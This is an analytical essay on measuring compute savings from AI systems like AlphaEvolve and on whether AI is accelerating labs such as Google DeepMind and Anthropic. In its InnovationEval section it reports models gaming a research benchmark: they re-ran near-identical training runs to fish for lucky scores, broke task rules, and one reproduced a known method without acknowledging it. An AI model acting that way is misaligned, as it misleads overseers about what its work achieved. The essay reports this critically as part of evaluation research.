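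A's credit is almost twice as large if it comes first. The last row removes the effect of order by averaging A's and B's credit over both orders. This is the Shapley rule from game theory. With more systems, it averages each system's added saving over every possible order. The shares add up to the total, and two systems that contribute identically get the same share.

The Shapley rule needs data that labs rarely have. To use it here, the lab must know what B would recover without A, even if B has never run without it. With ten systems, the lab would have to measure or estimate the saving from each of 1,024 combinations.

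The Shapley rule divides a past saving fairly, so it is more useful for an annual report than for a budget. If B is already running and the lab is deciding whether to pay for A, the relevant number is the 0.4% that A would add, not its Shapley share of 0.55%.

The result also depends on which contributors the lab counts. A search like AlphaEvolve's needs both a language model and an evaluator, and neither saves anything alone. If together they recover 0.7%, the rule gives each 0.35%. But if the lab counts the evaluator's simulator and scoring code as separate contributors, and the search needs both, the model's share falls to a third of the total, or about 0.23%, even though it does the same work.

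### Holdbacks and randomised rollouts

A lab could learn much more about these savings by running experiments. In a holdback, part of the fleet stays on the old version while the rest runs the new one, so changes in demand affect both. On a fleet of a million machines, keeping 5% on the old scheduling rule would lose about 350 machines' worth of capacity. Engineers would also have to maintain the old version.

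Spotify recommends leaving one group without any of the changes under study, which makes it possible to measure their combined effect. To separate A from B, a lab would need four groups: one with neither system, one with A, one with B and one with both. In the invented example, the savings in these groups would be 0%, 0.7%, 0.6% and 1.0%. These four figures are enough to apply the Shapley rule to two systems.

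The baseline drifts during a long holdback. Suppose the new rule beats the old one by 0.7% in its first year. Two years later the jobs have changed, and the old rule, which nobody has adjusted, wastes a further 0.5%. If the new rule works as well as before, the holdback now shows a gain of 1.2%. But engineers would probably have adjusted the old rule if it were still running the whole fleet, so 1.2% gives the new rule too much credit.

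Google already runs randomised experiments on its infrastructure. According to Google Cloud, a typical experiment applies a change to 1% of the fleet and compares it with another 1% that has a similar mix of machine types. *Beyond malloc efficiency to fleet efficiency*, a paper on the software that reserves memory for Google's programs, reports both a 1% experiment and measurements from the full rollout. The new version of that software cut the memory wasted through fragmentation by 26%.

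This works well when a change affects each machine separately, but less well when machines share jobs, because a change to one group can then affect the other. Abseil's *Performance Tip of the Week #95*, from a series published with Google's open-source C++ library, gives an example. If software improves on some machines, they become less busy, and the scheduler may send them more work. Busier machines run each job more slowly, so the experiment makes the improvement look smaller than it is. For web services, several teams avoid a similar problem by dividing the whole system into "stripes" and keeping each request within one stripe.

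A scheduling rule should therefore be randomised by cluster, for example by introducing it to clusters in random order and comparing them with those still waiting. The main drawback is that the last clusters miss out on months of savings. Spillover is still possible if users send jobs to whichever cluster has room. A cluster with a better rule would then attract extra jobs, perhaps ones that fit nowhere else, which would make scheduling easier on the other clusters.

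Ling and colleagues used NILAS on half of the machines in three pools and the old scheduler on the other half, so that changes in workload wouldn't distort the result. The share of empty machines rose by 2.3, 2.7 and 9.2 percentage points, so even a scheduler that clearly works can produce four times as large a gain in one pool as in another.

Google can measure stranded capacity accurately only for a whole pool, so splitting a pool in half didn't work for this measurement. Instead, Google switched an entire pool to NILAS and used a statistical model to forecast what would have happened without it. NILAS reduced stranded CPU by 3%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.5% to 5.5%.

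With that much uncertainty, a 0.7% gain in one pool would be indistinguishable from no gain. If pools were similar and independent, averaging results from about 50 of them would narrow the margin of error from ±2.5 percentage points to about ±0.35. Google has enough machines for this, but only Google knows whether it has enough comparable pools.

### Switching a change off again

Turning off a change to see whether the saving disappears usually uses less compute than a holdback, because the lab loses the saving only during the test. Google's engineers did something similar when they returned a Borg cell to its normal setting at the end of a four-week experiment. Turning off a change works well for a kernel, because the next training step can use the old version. Reversing thousands of small code edits is much harder once programmers have built on them.

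Switching a scheduler back to its old rule for a short test would probably understate the saving, because jobs already running stay where the new rule put them. At Google, 88% of virtual machines run for less than an hour but use only 2% of the resources. Worah and Maas report that those running for more than 30 days use 18%. After a week on the old rule, a sizeable part of the fleet would still be running jobs where the new rule had placed them.

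Overlapping systems cause a different problem, because their individual savings don't add up to the total. In the invented example, switching off A while B keeps running loses 0.4%, and switching off B while A keeps running loses 0.3%. Adding these gives 0.7%, although the two systems together save 1.0%. Testing each system with the other switched off and adding the results gives 1.3%. To measure the total, a lab has to switch both off at once.

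### Engineers with and without the AI system

None of these experiments shows what engineers would have found without AI. The most direct way to learn that is to give several teams the same problem, evaluator, deadline and compute, and let only some of them use the AI system. Such a trial would measure how much compute each team saved and how long it took to find the saving. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes regularly comparing people alone, AI alone and the two together.

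The main expense is skilled engineers' time. Chan and colleagues point out that testing the AI alone is inexpensive when a result from human experts already exists. AlphaEvolve's results partly fit this description, because Google compared its scheduling rule and its kernel with versions that engineers had already written. But those versions only show what the engineers produced in the time they were given, not what they could have done with a few more weeks and thousands of runs in the simulator.

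The choice of problems also affects the result. Chan and colleagues note that well-defined tasks that many agents can attempt in parallel suit AI working alone, while long, ambiguous ones suit people and AI working together. A trial using only scheduling and kernel problems would therefore favour the AI system. And a lab can't reuse a problem once the answer is known. Google has published AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule, so both engineers and newer language models may have seen it.

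Recruiting people to work without AI has also become difficult. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran a trial in which 57 experienced developers submitted tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and one completed none of the tasks that had to be done without it.

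METR concluded that its data probably understated the benefit of AI and was only weak evidence of its size. It is considering giving everyone fixed tasks, which would stop developers from choosing what to submit. A lab could assign such tasks to its staff, but engineers who have used AI every day for two years may be slower without it than they were before they started using it, which would exaggerate the AI's benefit.

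Replacing only the search method is much cheaper. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, did this with nine mathematics problems from the AlphaEvolve white paper. They couldn't run AlphaEvolve, so they used ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system that works similarly, and compared it with two simple methods. The budget was $20 per problem for each method.

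One simple method was to ask a language model for many programs and keep the best. This matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems. The other was to show the model a random selection of its earlier working programs, regardless of score, and this matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six. The second method also matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on four, probably with a much smaller budget.

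These results seem to conflict with Google's own tests, in which AlphaEvolve did clearly worse without its evolutionary search. The choice of problems may partly explain this. One of Google's two tests used the sphere-packing problem, where AlphaEvolve's published result was 593 spheres, against 438 for both simple methods and 402 for ShinkaEvolve. The value of an elaborate search evidently varies a lot between problems. Neither group tested a scheduler or a kernel, so the tests don't show whether finding AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule required the full system or whether Gemini could have found it after a few thousand plain requests.

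### What people contributed

Gideoni and colleagues also found that the way people set up a problem can matter more than the search. For one problem, where lower numbers are better, AlphaEvolve had improved the best known result from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues rewrote the problem by hand so that the search covered a wider range of solutions. ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods then all reached 0.3482, an improvement about twenty times as large as AlphaEvolve's.

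Hints in the prompt also affected the results. On a problem about packing circles into a square, ShinkaEvolve reached its best published result in all three runs when the prompt included expert advice, but in only one of three without it. If a lab gives its own system better hints than it gives the alternatives, some of the credit the system gets belongs to the person who wrote the prompt.

Novikov and colleagues had similar help with their mathematics. Outside mathematicians, including Terence Tao, suggested most of the problems that led to discoveries and advised on how to present them to AlphaEvolve. For some matrix multiplication problems, the team got better results by putting its own ideas into the starting program.

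For the scheduling problem, people chose to improve Borg's scoring rule, reduced the task to a function of four numbers, supplied the simulator, and decided that the results were good enough to deploy. Their choices made the problem small enough to solve with a few lines of code. AlphaEvolve still found a rule that Google's engineers had missed during years of work on Borg, and it is hard to credit anyone else with finding it.

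Toner and colleagues suggest treating each improvement as a scientific paper and tracking the share for which AI would deserve first authorship. This is a sensible way to summarise many cases, though people will disagree about individual ones. AlphaEvolve has a good claim to first authorship of the scheduling rule, but the people who rewrote the problem deserve most of the credit for the improvement to 0.3482.

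Subtracting the counterfactual doesn't show how to divide credit between people and AI. Without AlphaEvolve there might have been no new rule, and without the simulator there would have been none. Google could therefore lose the full 0.7% saving by removing either one. But 0.7% can't be each one's share of the saving, because the shares would add up to 1.4%.

The human share of the work may also shrink with repetition. A simulator takes a lot of work to build, but engineers can reuse it for many searches. If the first search takes six months of their time and the tenth takes a week, the tenth is better evidence of how much of the work AI can do.

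### The searches that failed

Novikov and colleagues report how often AlphaEvolve succeeded in mathematics, but not in infrastructure. On over 50 mathematical problems, it matched the best known result about 75% of the time, improved on it about 20% of the time, and fell short in the remaining 5% or so. The white paper describes only four engineering problems, and AlphaEvolve found an improvement on all of them. The 2026 progress report is introduced as a collection of the system's "most significant impact to date".

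We don't know whether Google tried four infrastructure problems or forty. The number makes a big difference to the gain we should expect from the next search, though it doesn't affect whether the scheduling rule recovers 0.7%. If one search in four produces a 0.7% gain, the average is about 0.18% per search, and if one in forty does, it is about 0.02%. Chan and colleagues expect selective reporting to bias published test results for AI research too, because companies have good reasons to share strong results and can leave out weak ones. ECO is a useful exception, since Google reported how many of ECO's edits failed automatic checks or were rejected by reviewers.

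Keeping only the changes that test well can also inflate the measured size of each saving. Suppose a lab tests 100 changes that do nothing, and random error in each measurement is typically 0.5 percentage points. If the lab keeps every change that appears to save at least 0.8%, about five will pass by luck, with an average apparent saving of about 1%. The lab could then add these up and announce a total saving of 5% when the true figure is zero.

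This is known as the winner's curse. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, describe how Meta corrects for it in its product experiments. The basic idea is to move each estimate towards zero, and to move noisy estimates further:

corrected saving = measured saving × V ÷ (V + E)

V is the variance of the true effects in past experiments, and E is the variance of the measurement error. If the two are equal, the correction reduces a measured saving of 0.7% to 0.35%. Meta's version adjusts the correction for each experiment, so that very large effects hardly change.

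Nobody outside Google can apply this to the 0.7%, because Google hasn't published the measurement error. The figure is probably less inflated than most, because Google measured it after deployment instead of relying on the simulator scores used to pick the winning rule. Inflation is a greater risk for totals that combine many small edits, especially if engineers use the same measurement to decide which edits to keep and to calculate the savings.

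### When a rough figure is enough

A lab could reasonably reply that it only has to decide whether to keep using the system, and that a rough figure is enough for that. For the invented lab whose fleet costs $4 billion a year, a 0.7% saving is worth $28 million a year. Even if the lab would have saved 90% of that without the system, the remaining $2.8 million would easily cover a search that cost $1 million in compute and engineers' time.

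Careful experiments also take money and engineering time that could go towards finding new savings. Mudd and colleagues call large-scale replication studies "prohibitively expensive", and they reject running fewer, better experiments because that would limit how many ideas Meta can test.

I think this reply is right about the decision to continue, but the same rough figure can be badly wrong for other decisions. If deep reinforcement learning would have recovered 0.6% of the invented lab's fleet, AlphaEvolve's advantage is worth $4 million a year instead of $28 million. That difference matters to a lab choosing between the two methods, and to anyone who treats the saving as evidence of how much AI research AI can do. Chan and colleagues make a similar point about gains in compute efficiency, which can come from better algorithms, better data or larger training runs and so needn't reflect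 automation.

A lab could get a better estimate for very little money by keeping a log. Before each search, engineers would write down what they would try without the AI system, how much they would expect to save and how long it would take. Afterwards they would record the result, including when the search found nothing. Their guesses would often be wrong, and enthusiasm for the system or worry about their jobs would bias some of them. But after fifty searches the lab would know how often its searches failed and have a rough idea of how much of the saving it would have made without the system.

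## Whether whole labs are measurably faster

Scheduling rules and kernels are a small part of AI research. Staff also plan experiments, prepare data and interpret results, so a lab that saves 1% on training could be moving much faster overall, or no faster at all. Some labs and outside researchers have therefore tried to measure a whole lab's AI R&D acceleration, meaning how much faster its research and development goes because AI does some of the work.

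The usual method is to follow a capability index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. A single benchmark stops being informative once models get nearly everything right, whereas an index can keep rising as its makers add harder tests. If a lab's best models used to gain 14 points a year and now gain 28, then

acceleration = points per year now ÷ points per year before = 28 ÷ 14 = 2

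This ratio reflects every cause of faster progress, such as more chips and more staff. Working out AI's share is a separate step that raises the same counterfactual question as measuring a single saving.

### Google DeepMind's steady trend

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the safety and security report for that model, finds that "there is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" and that AI is automating some components of the work while people remain involved. Neither finding measures compute savings.

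Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more compute and organisational investment. That is plausible, but an outsider would need to know how much extra compute went into Argon, and how much that usually raises a score, to check it.

Argon also does well on Epoch AI's own index. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give it a score of 166, level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, and write that Gemini is the closest it has been to the frontier since February. A lab can catch up by spending more or by working faster, and the score doesn't show which.

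The automation figures show much more change than the steady index. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) cites several of these figures from the Argon report. AI writes over 75% of the lab's production code. The share of code changes in which AI did roughly three-quarters of the work rose from about 44% in April to 91% in September, but about 88% of changes needed repeated human guidance or contributions.

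These numbers are compatible, because AI can write nearly every line of a change even when an engineer has to redirect it several times. They are also weak evidence of how much faster a lab works. Suppose writing code takes up 30% of a research project and AI makes that part three times as fast. The project then takes 80% as long as before, so the lab is 1.25 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the project would go only 1.43 times as fast. The gain would be smaller if researchers spent much of the project waiting for chips to run their experiments.

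### What Kavukcuoglu said in November

A few weeks later, the head of Google DeepMind seemed to contradict the report. In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu said recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors, was a major factor in the lab's recent progress. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, explains that AI now helps Google's researchers design models, tune settings, generate training data and find bugs. Kavukcuoglu credited this with better models and faster releases, but didn't claim that the process runs on its own. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026) adds that AI agents already control part of the compute used to develop the next Gemini models, though this doesn't show whether they use it more efficiently than people would.

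The two statements can both be true, because AI can do a lot of a lab's work without making its trend any steeper. Suppose a lab needed 100 units of research work to gain 14 points on the index last year, and needs 130 units for the same gain this year because the easy ideas have gone. Its staff do 100 units in both years, and AI does the other 30 this year. The index rises by 14 points each year, so a chart of it would show no acceleration. AI was still a major factor in the second year's progress, because the gain would have been about 11 points without it.

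The statements also cover different periods. The Argon report came out in October, whereas the interview followed the release of four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. But the number of releases is a poor measure of pace. Faisal describes the four models as different trade-offs between speed and depth, so they may share much of the same underlying work.

The causes are still in some dispute. The report attributed Argon's above-trend score to compute and organisational investment, while Kavukcuoglu attributed much of the improvement in a series that includes Argon to self-improvement. The report is the better evidence because it relies on an index trend that could have come out differently, whereas Kavukcuoglu did not quantify his "major factor". More compute is also a serious alternative explanation for any recent gain, since Alphabet plans to spend nearly $205 billion on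 infrastructure this year. A company also has some reason to play down acceleration in a safety report, where it would cause concern, and to play it up in an interview that investors will read.

### What a steady trend can hide

Google's steady index is consistent with the savings credited to AlphaEvolve, because a saving of around 1% is far too small to see in a capability trend.

Suppose a lab's effective compute, which is its compute multiplied by the efficiency of its training methods, grows tenfold each year while its index rises by 14 points. Cutting training time by 1% gives the lab about 1% more effective compute, which it would have gained anyway in a little over a day and a half. The saving therefore produces a one-time gain of about 0.06 points on the index. A typical error of 1 point in a model's score would be about sixteen times as large.

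Now suppose something more generous, that AI makes the whole lab 1% faster for good. The index would then rise by 14.14 points a year instead of 14. The error in a measured slope is roughly

error in slope ≈ (error in each score ÷ years covered) × √(12 ÷ number of models)

For a lab to have an 80% chance of detecting a change, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the change must be about 2.8 times this error. The table shows how many models a lab would have to test over two years, assuming it already knows its old pace exactly.

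| True speed-up of the lab | Extra points per year | Models needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.14 | about 1,200 |
| 5% | 0.7 | about 48 |
| 10% | 1.4 | about 12 |

No lab produces 1,200 new leading models in two years, and a recent change in pace is even harder to detect. With five models over eight months, the margin of error on the slope is about a third of the slope in either direction. A lab that had sped up by a quarter could still honestly report a steady trend, though one that had doubled its pace probably couldn't.

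The old trend already includes savings of this kind. Google's engineers were improving Borg and writing faster kernels long before AlphaEvolve, and those improvements helped produce the pace now used as the baseline. If AI rather than engineers finds the next few 1% savings, the index may keep rising at the same rate as before.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the most thorough outside study of a lab's pace so far, reached a very different conclusion about Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and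 the use of AI. METR took no payment, but it used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage from the assessment that calls METR's access to Anthropic "unprecedented" and lists scores for internal models and forecasts for a future one. However, as *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes, METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

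METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of the METR staff involved held this view. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared the index's slope since October 2025 with its slope before then.

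| Estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

With only a few data points, a one-off jump can look like a lasting acceleration, so the choice of analysis matters. Suppose a lab usually gains 14 points a year, but one year a new model adds a one-off 6 points on top of that. The lab gains 20 points that year and seems to be progressing 1.4 times as fast, although it may return to 14 the year after. When Epoch AI tested whether AI capabilities in general had accelerated, it compared a single straight line, a line that bends once, separate lines for reasoning models and other models, and several kinds of curve. Each can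 fit the same scores fairly well but imply a different rate of progress today.

Mowshowitz accepts that one could argue from the public models alone that there was a single jump, at Claude Mythos, and no other change in pace. That argument is much harder to defend when the internal models are included. The estimate rises from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic document to about 1.9 with the newest internal models.

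METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's early scores may have understated how good its models were, which would make its later progress look faster than it was and mean that 1.9 is too high. Or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case adding their scores presumably distorts the comparison, and 1.9 may be about right.

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If the pace has doubled from 1 to 2, other causes account for 0.2 of the increase. The lab would be moving at 1.2 without AI, so AI makes it about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. If the pace has actually risen only to 1.4, the same calculation gives about 1.3.

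Lorica reports that METR is confident the change isn't explained by faster growth in training compute, the most obvious alternative. METR also thinks other factors played a larger part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. So some of the acceleration came before AI was its main cause, and the 80% figure depends on METR's judgement about when that changed.

### The evidence Anthropic redacted

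Readers can't check that judgement, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence for it. METR writes that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for METR's conclusions about risk. Their agreement allowed Anthropic to redact any non-public information and METR to disclose that Anthropic had done so. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster.

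According to Mowshowitz, the redacted material includes the analysis of bottlenecks. That is a serious loss, since METR also concluded that no clear bottleneck would stop Anthropic from accelerating further over the next year. Outsiders would want to examine whether chips, staff or ideas will run short first.

Mowshowitz thinks the public evidence is the part of a stronger case that METR was allowed to show. This may be true, but METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to combine it. METR's conclusion deserves more weight than a company's claim about itself, because METR saw the data and had no obvious reason to flatter Anthropic. People who haven't seen the redacted evidence have only one index with a wide margin of error and the opinion of well-placed evaluators.

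The figure of two has attracted particular attention because Anthropic's safety policy uses it as a threshold. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), meeting the threshold requires overall progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the increase to be plausibly due to AI. Anthropic said in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the study or see the unredacted version, thinks it already has.

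Anthropic's earlier statements also put its speed-up from AI close to a doubling. Its public risk report in August described a large speed-up that fell short of that. Brinsa reports that the private version had a central estimate just below two and said the company might plausibly have exceeded two. METR calculated from figures in that version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

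An interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is too wide to distinguish an acceleration of 1.97 from one of 2. The difference matters for what Anthropic's policy requires, but the company's actual speed would be almost the same in either case.

METR's result doesn't show that Google's assessment of itself is wrong, because the two companies use different indexes and Anthropic may have gained more from AI. A study of Google that ran as long as METR's might find some acceleration there too.

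### Eight times as much code

Anthropic reports on its page about recursive self-improvement that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Merging means adding a change to the shared code. The rate was constant from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of only suggesting it, and rose faster in 2026 as models worked alone for longer.

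Anthropic itself warns that the figure is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it measures the number of lines of code, not their quality. A model may write thirty lines where an engineer would have written ten. Easier coding also encourages people to build things they wouldn't have bothered with before, such as a chart they will look at once.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated how much the eightfold rise would increase a researcher's total output if each line of code were as good and as concise as before. In every model Kwa tried, coding agents alone would more than double output. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

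A standard formula from economics shows why the assumptions matter so much:

research output = codeᵃ × other work¹⁻ᵃ

Here a is the weight of code in producing research. If other work stays the same, eight times as much code multiplies a researcher's output by 2 if a is one third, by 2.8 if a is a half, and by 1.5 if a is a fifth. If half of the new code is padding, so that the real increase is fourfold, output is multiplied by 1.6 when a is one third.

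Doubling each researcher's productivity also needn't double the lab's pace. Researchers who think of twice as many experiments need twice as many chips to run them, and without the extra chips many experiments will wait in a queue.

Asking staff how much AI helps them is easier than modelling it, but less reliable. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and Anthropic's framing could have influenced the answers. METR's earlier research had also found it difficult to get accurate answers to surveys like this.

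People who follow the field closely have disagreed widely about the size of the effect. Mowshowitz notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up work by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, while an Anthropic document from September estimated a factor of at least 1.5.

### Can AI find a new training method?

Another approach is to test AI models directly on research. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) draws on METR's tests of public models and reports that the relevant abilities are also getting harder to measure. OpenAI has published its own account of research acceleration inside the company, though a company's account is no substitute for such tests. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) cites that account among the evidence that AI can do parts of AI research, but argues that the obvious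 gap is in carrying out a whole research project.

Owen and Bye describe InnovationEval, Epoch AI's test of whether a model can invent a training method as good as one people recently invented. The human method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Epoch AI chose two models that had not been trained on the SDPO paper, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours, no internet access and a strong existing method to beat.

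Fable 5's method produced no improvement. Sol's achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, apparently by copying older methods it had access to, but it made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar training time and excluded improvements that broke the task's rules, Sol's share fell to 15%. This is the same accounting problem as with kernels, since a lab that ignored the slower training would have credited Sol with more than twice as much.

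Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a good score. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). This exploits the winner's curse. If the scores of identical runs typically vary by 1 point, the best of ten will be about 1.5 points above the average. Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to check all of the research carefully, which would use up some of the time that AI saves.

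Two newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, but neither matched its result. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of the method from memory, without acknowledging it. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments. Models therefore seem to have difficulty carrying out ideas as well as coming up with them.

InnovationEval and AlphaEvolve both gave models a score to improve, so the contrast between their results doesn't by itself show that AI can raise a defined score but can't discover anything new. One difference is how much compute each attempt takes. AlphaEvolve can test thousands of scheduling rules in a simulator. If one training run takes 50 GPU-hours, 3,000 GPU-hours allow only 60 attempts, and noise makes many of those hard to interpret. A researcher then has to choose carefully what to try, and having many mediocre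 ideas helps much less.

The other difference is how much people decide in advance. Google's engineers had narrowed the scheduling problem before the search began, whereas a model looking for a new training method has to identify which part of training to change.

Princeton researchers found a similar pattern with a different test. Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese article from Nature Portfolio, describes how Sayash Kapoor and colleagues gave a system built on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was how to control a chatbot's personality precisely, and the other was how to build a fault detector for a type of neural network. The system had six days and $3,000 of compute for each. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded its work 2 out of 6 on one question and 1 out of 6 on the other.

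The system did the engineering well, running hundreds of experiments in a few days without getting stuck on errors. Unlike the models in InnovationEval, it didn't cheat. Its weakness was scientific judgement. It settled on a hypothesis too early, rarely backtracked when a method failed, and reviewed its own work too leniently. It also left much of its time and compute unused, so a larger budget alone probably wouldn't have helped. Some other experts thought better software around the model would solve part of the problem.

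InnovationEval compares the models with a single human method, and they might have done better or worse against a different one. SDPO also sets a high bar, because it is an idea that worked. Most human research projects don't produce anything as good, and a team of engineers with 3,000 GPU-hours and the same instructions might well have failed too. No human group was tested under the same conditions, so the 15% figure shows how AI compares with one successful paper, but not how far it is from a typical researcher.

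In both tests, the AI also worked alone, while at Anthropic and Google it works with people who choose the direction and notice when an experiment has gone wrong. A lab could double its pace by having AI agents quickly carry out its researchers' ideas, even if the agents never had a good idea themselves.

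## What saved compute is worth and whether savings compound

Finding a saving costs money too, so a lab gains only what is left after paying for the search:

net saving = compute freed per year × value of that compute × years the change lasts − cost of the search

The cost of the search includes language model calls, machine time for testing candidates, and engineers' time. It should also include searches that found nothing, because the lab had to pay for those to get the one that worked.

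### Breaking even

The example below uses the 100 compute-hours per candidate that Novikov and colleagues consider feasible. It also assumes 5,000 candidates, $1 per compute-hour and one success in every four searches. They don't give the cost of the scheduling search, or say whether a compute-hour means an hour on a processor core, a whole machine or an AI chip.

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Evaluating 5,000 candidates for 100 hours each | $500,000 |
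| 5,000 model calls at 50 cents each | $2,500 |
| One engineer for a year | $500,000 |
| Three failed searches at the same cost | about $3 million |
| Total | about $4 million |

The model calls add little to the cost. Evaluation would cost much less if the lab rejected weak candidates early. If it rejected nine in ten after one hour, evaluating all 5,000 would take 54,500 hours instead of 500,000, and the engineer would account for about 90% of the cost of each search.

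A search costs roughly the same whatever the size of the fleet, but the saving grows with it. If the result is a rule that recovers 0.7%, the $4 million pays off at very different speeds:

| Yearly cost of the fleet | Value of 0.7% per year | Time to recover $4 million |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $0.7 million | 5.7 years |
| $4 billion | $28 million | 52 days |
| $40 billion | $280 million | 5 days |

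The smallest company would probably never get its money back, because that would take almost six years and its jobs and machines would change a lot in that time. The largest could profit from a search that recovered only 0.01% of its compute, worth $4 million a year. This is one reason to expect most published savings to come from a few very large companies, even if smaller ones use equally good models.

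How long a saving lasts matters as much as its size. If a rule recovers 0.7% of a fleet's compute in its first year and that percentage halves every year after, the total saving for a fleet of constant size equals only two years at 0.7%. But if the fleet doubles every year, the rule recovers the same amount of compute each year even though the percentage halves.

### What 0.7% is worth to Google

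Google hasn't put a dollar value on its scheduling rule, but its parent company's accounts allow a rough estimate. In its quarterly report for June 2026, Alphabet (2026) lists technical infrastructure in service that originally cost $247.2 billion. About 60% of that, or $148 billion, is servers and network equipment, and the rest is mostly data-centre land and buildings.

Buying 0.7% more servers and network equipment would have cost Google about $1.04 billion. This is a one-time saving, which comes to about $173 million a year if the equipment lasts six years.

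Depreciation, the accounting cost of equipment and buildings wearing out, gives a similar answer. *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet's depreciation was $8.37 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, depreciation is $33.5 billion a year, and 0.7% of it is $234 million. This total includes depreciation on offices, which a scheduler can't reduce, but leaves out electricity and maintenance.

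A reasonable estimate is therefore about $200 million a year at average cost, if the 0.7% applies to the whole fleet. If it applies only to general-purpose machines, and those make up 40% of the cost of servers and network equipment, the first method gives about $70 million.

Estimates based on capital expenditure are much larger. Gerut reports that Alphabet expects to spend about $200 billion in 2026 and $300 billion in 2027, and 0.7% of those sums is $1.4 billion and $2.1 billion. But this money buys equipment that will last for years, so neither figure is a yearly saving. Much of it also pays for buildings and AI chips, where the rule probably recovers little.

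### When capacity is scarce

Average cost is based on what Google paid for its machines. An extra machine is worth as much as the most valuable job still waiting for one, which can be much more than the average cost when capacity is short, or close to zero when machines are idle.

Google Cloud's profit margin, which Gerut reports as 36.2%, gives some idea of the difference. At that margin, each dollar of costs brings in about $1.57 of revenue, so capacity that cost $200 million would bring in at least $310 million if Google could rent it all out. Google does not lack customers, since Alphabet has a backlog of $567.7 billion in contracted revenue (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*). However, the scheduling rule recovers processor cores and memory, while many of those customers presumably want AI chips.

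Alphabet also can't easily turn a software saving into lower bills. Its October filing lists $924.4 billion of purchase commitments, up from $707 billion in June, and its energy contracts generally require it to pay for a minimum quantity even if it uses less. Alphabet evidently expects to need the capacity, since it added over $200 billion of commitments in three months. For Google, the scarce-capacity value is therefore probably a better estimate of what saved compute is worth than average cost, at least for recovered capacity that the waiting jobs can use.

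### The dollar figures in circulation

Outside guesses at the dollar value of the 0.7% vary widely. Fast Feed's *Google’s AlphaEvolve* gives $40 million in compute costs, Live in the Future's *Google's Algorithm-Writing AI Improved the Model That Powers It. Nobody Noticed* gives $500 million a year, and FoxxeLabs' *AlphaEvolve's Hidden Year* gives "billions of dollars".

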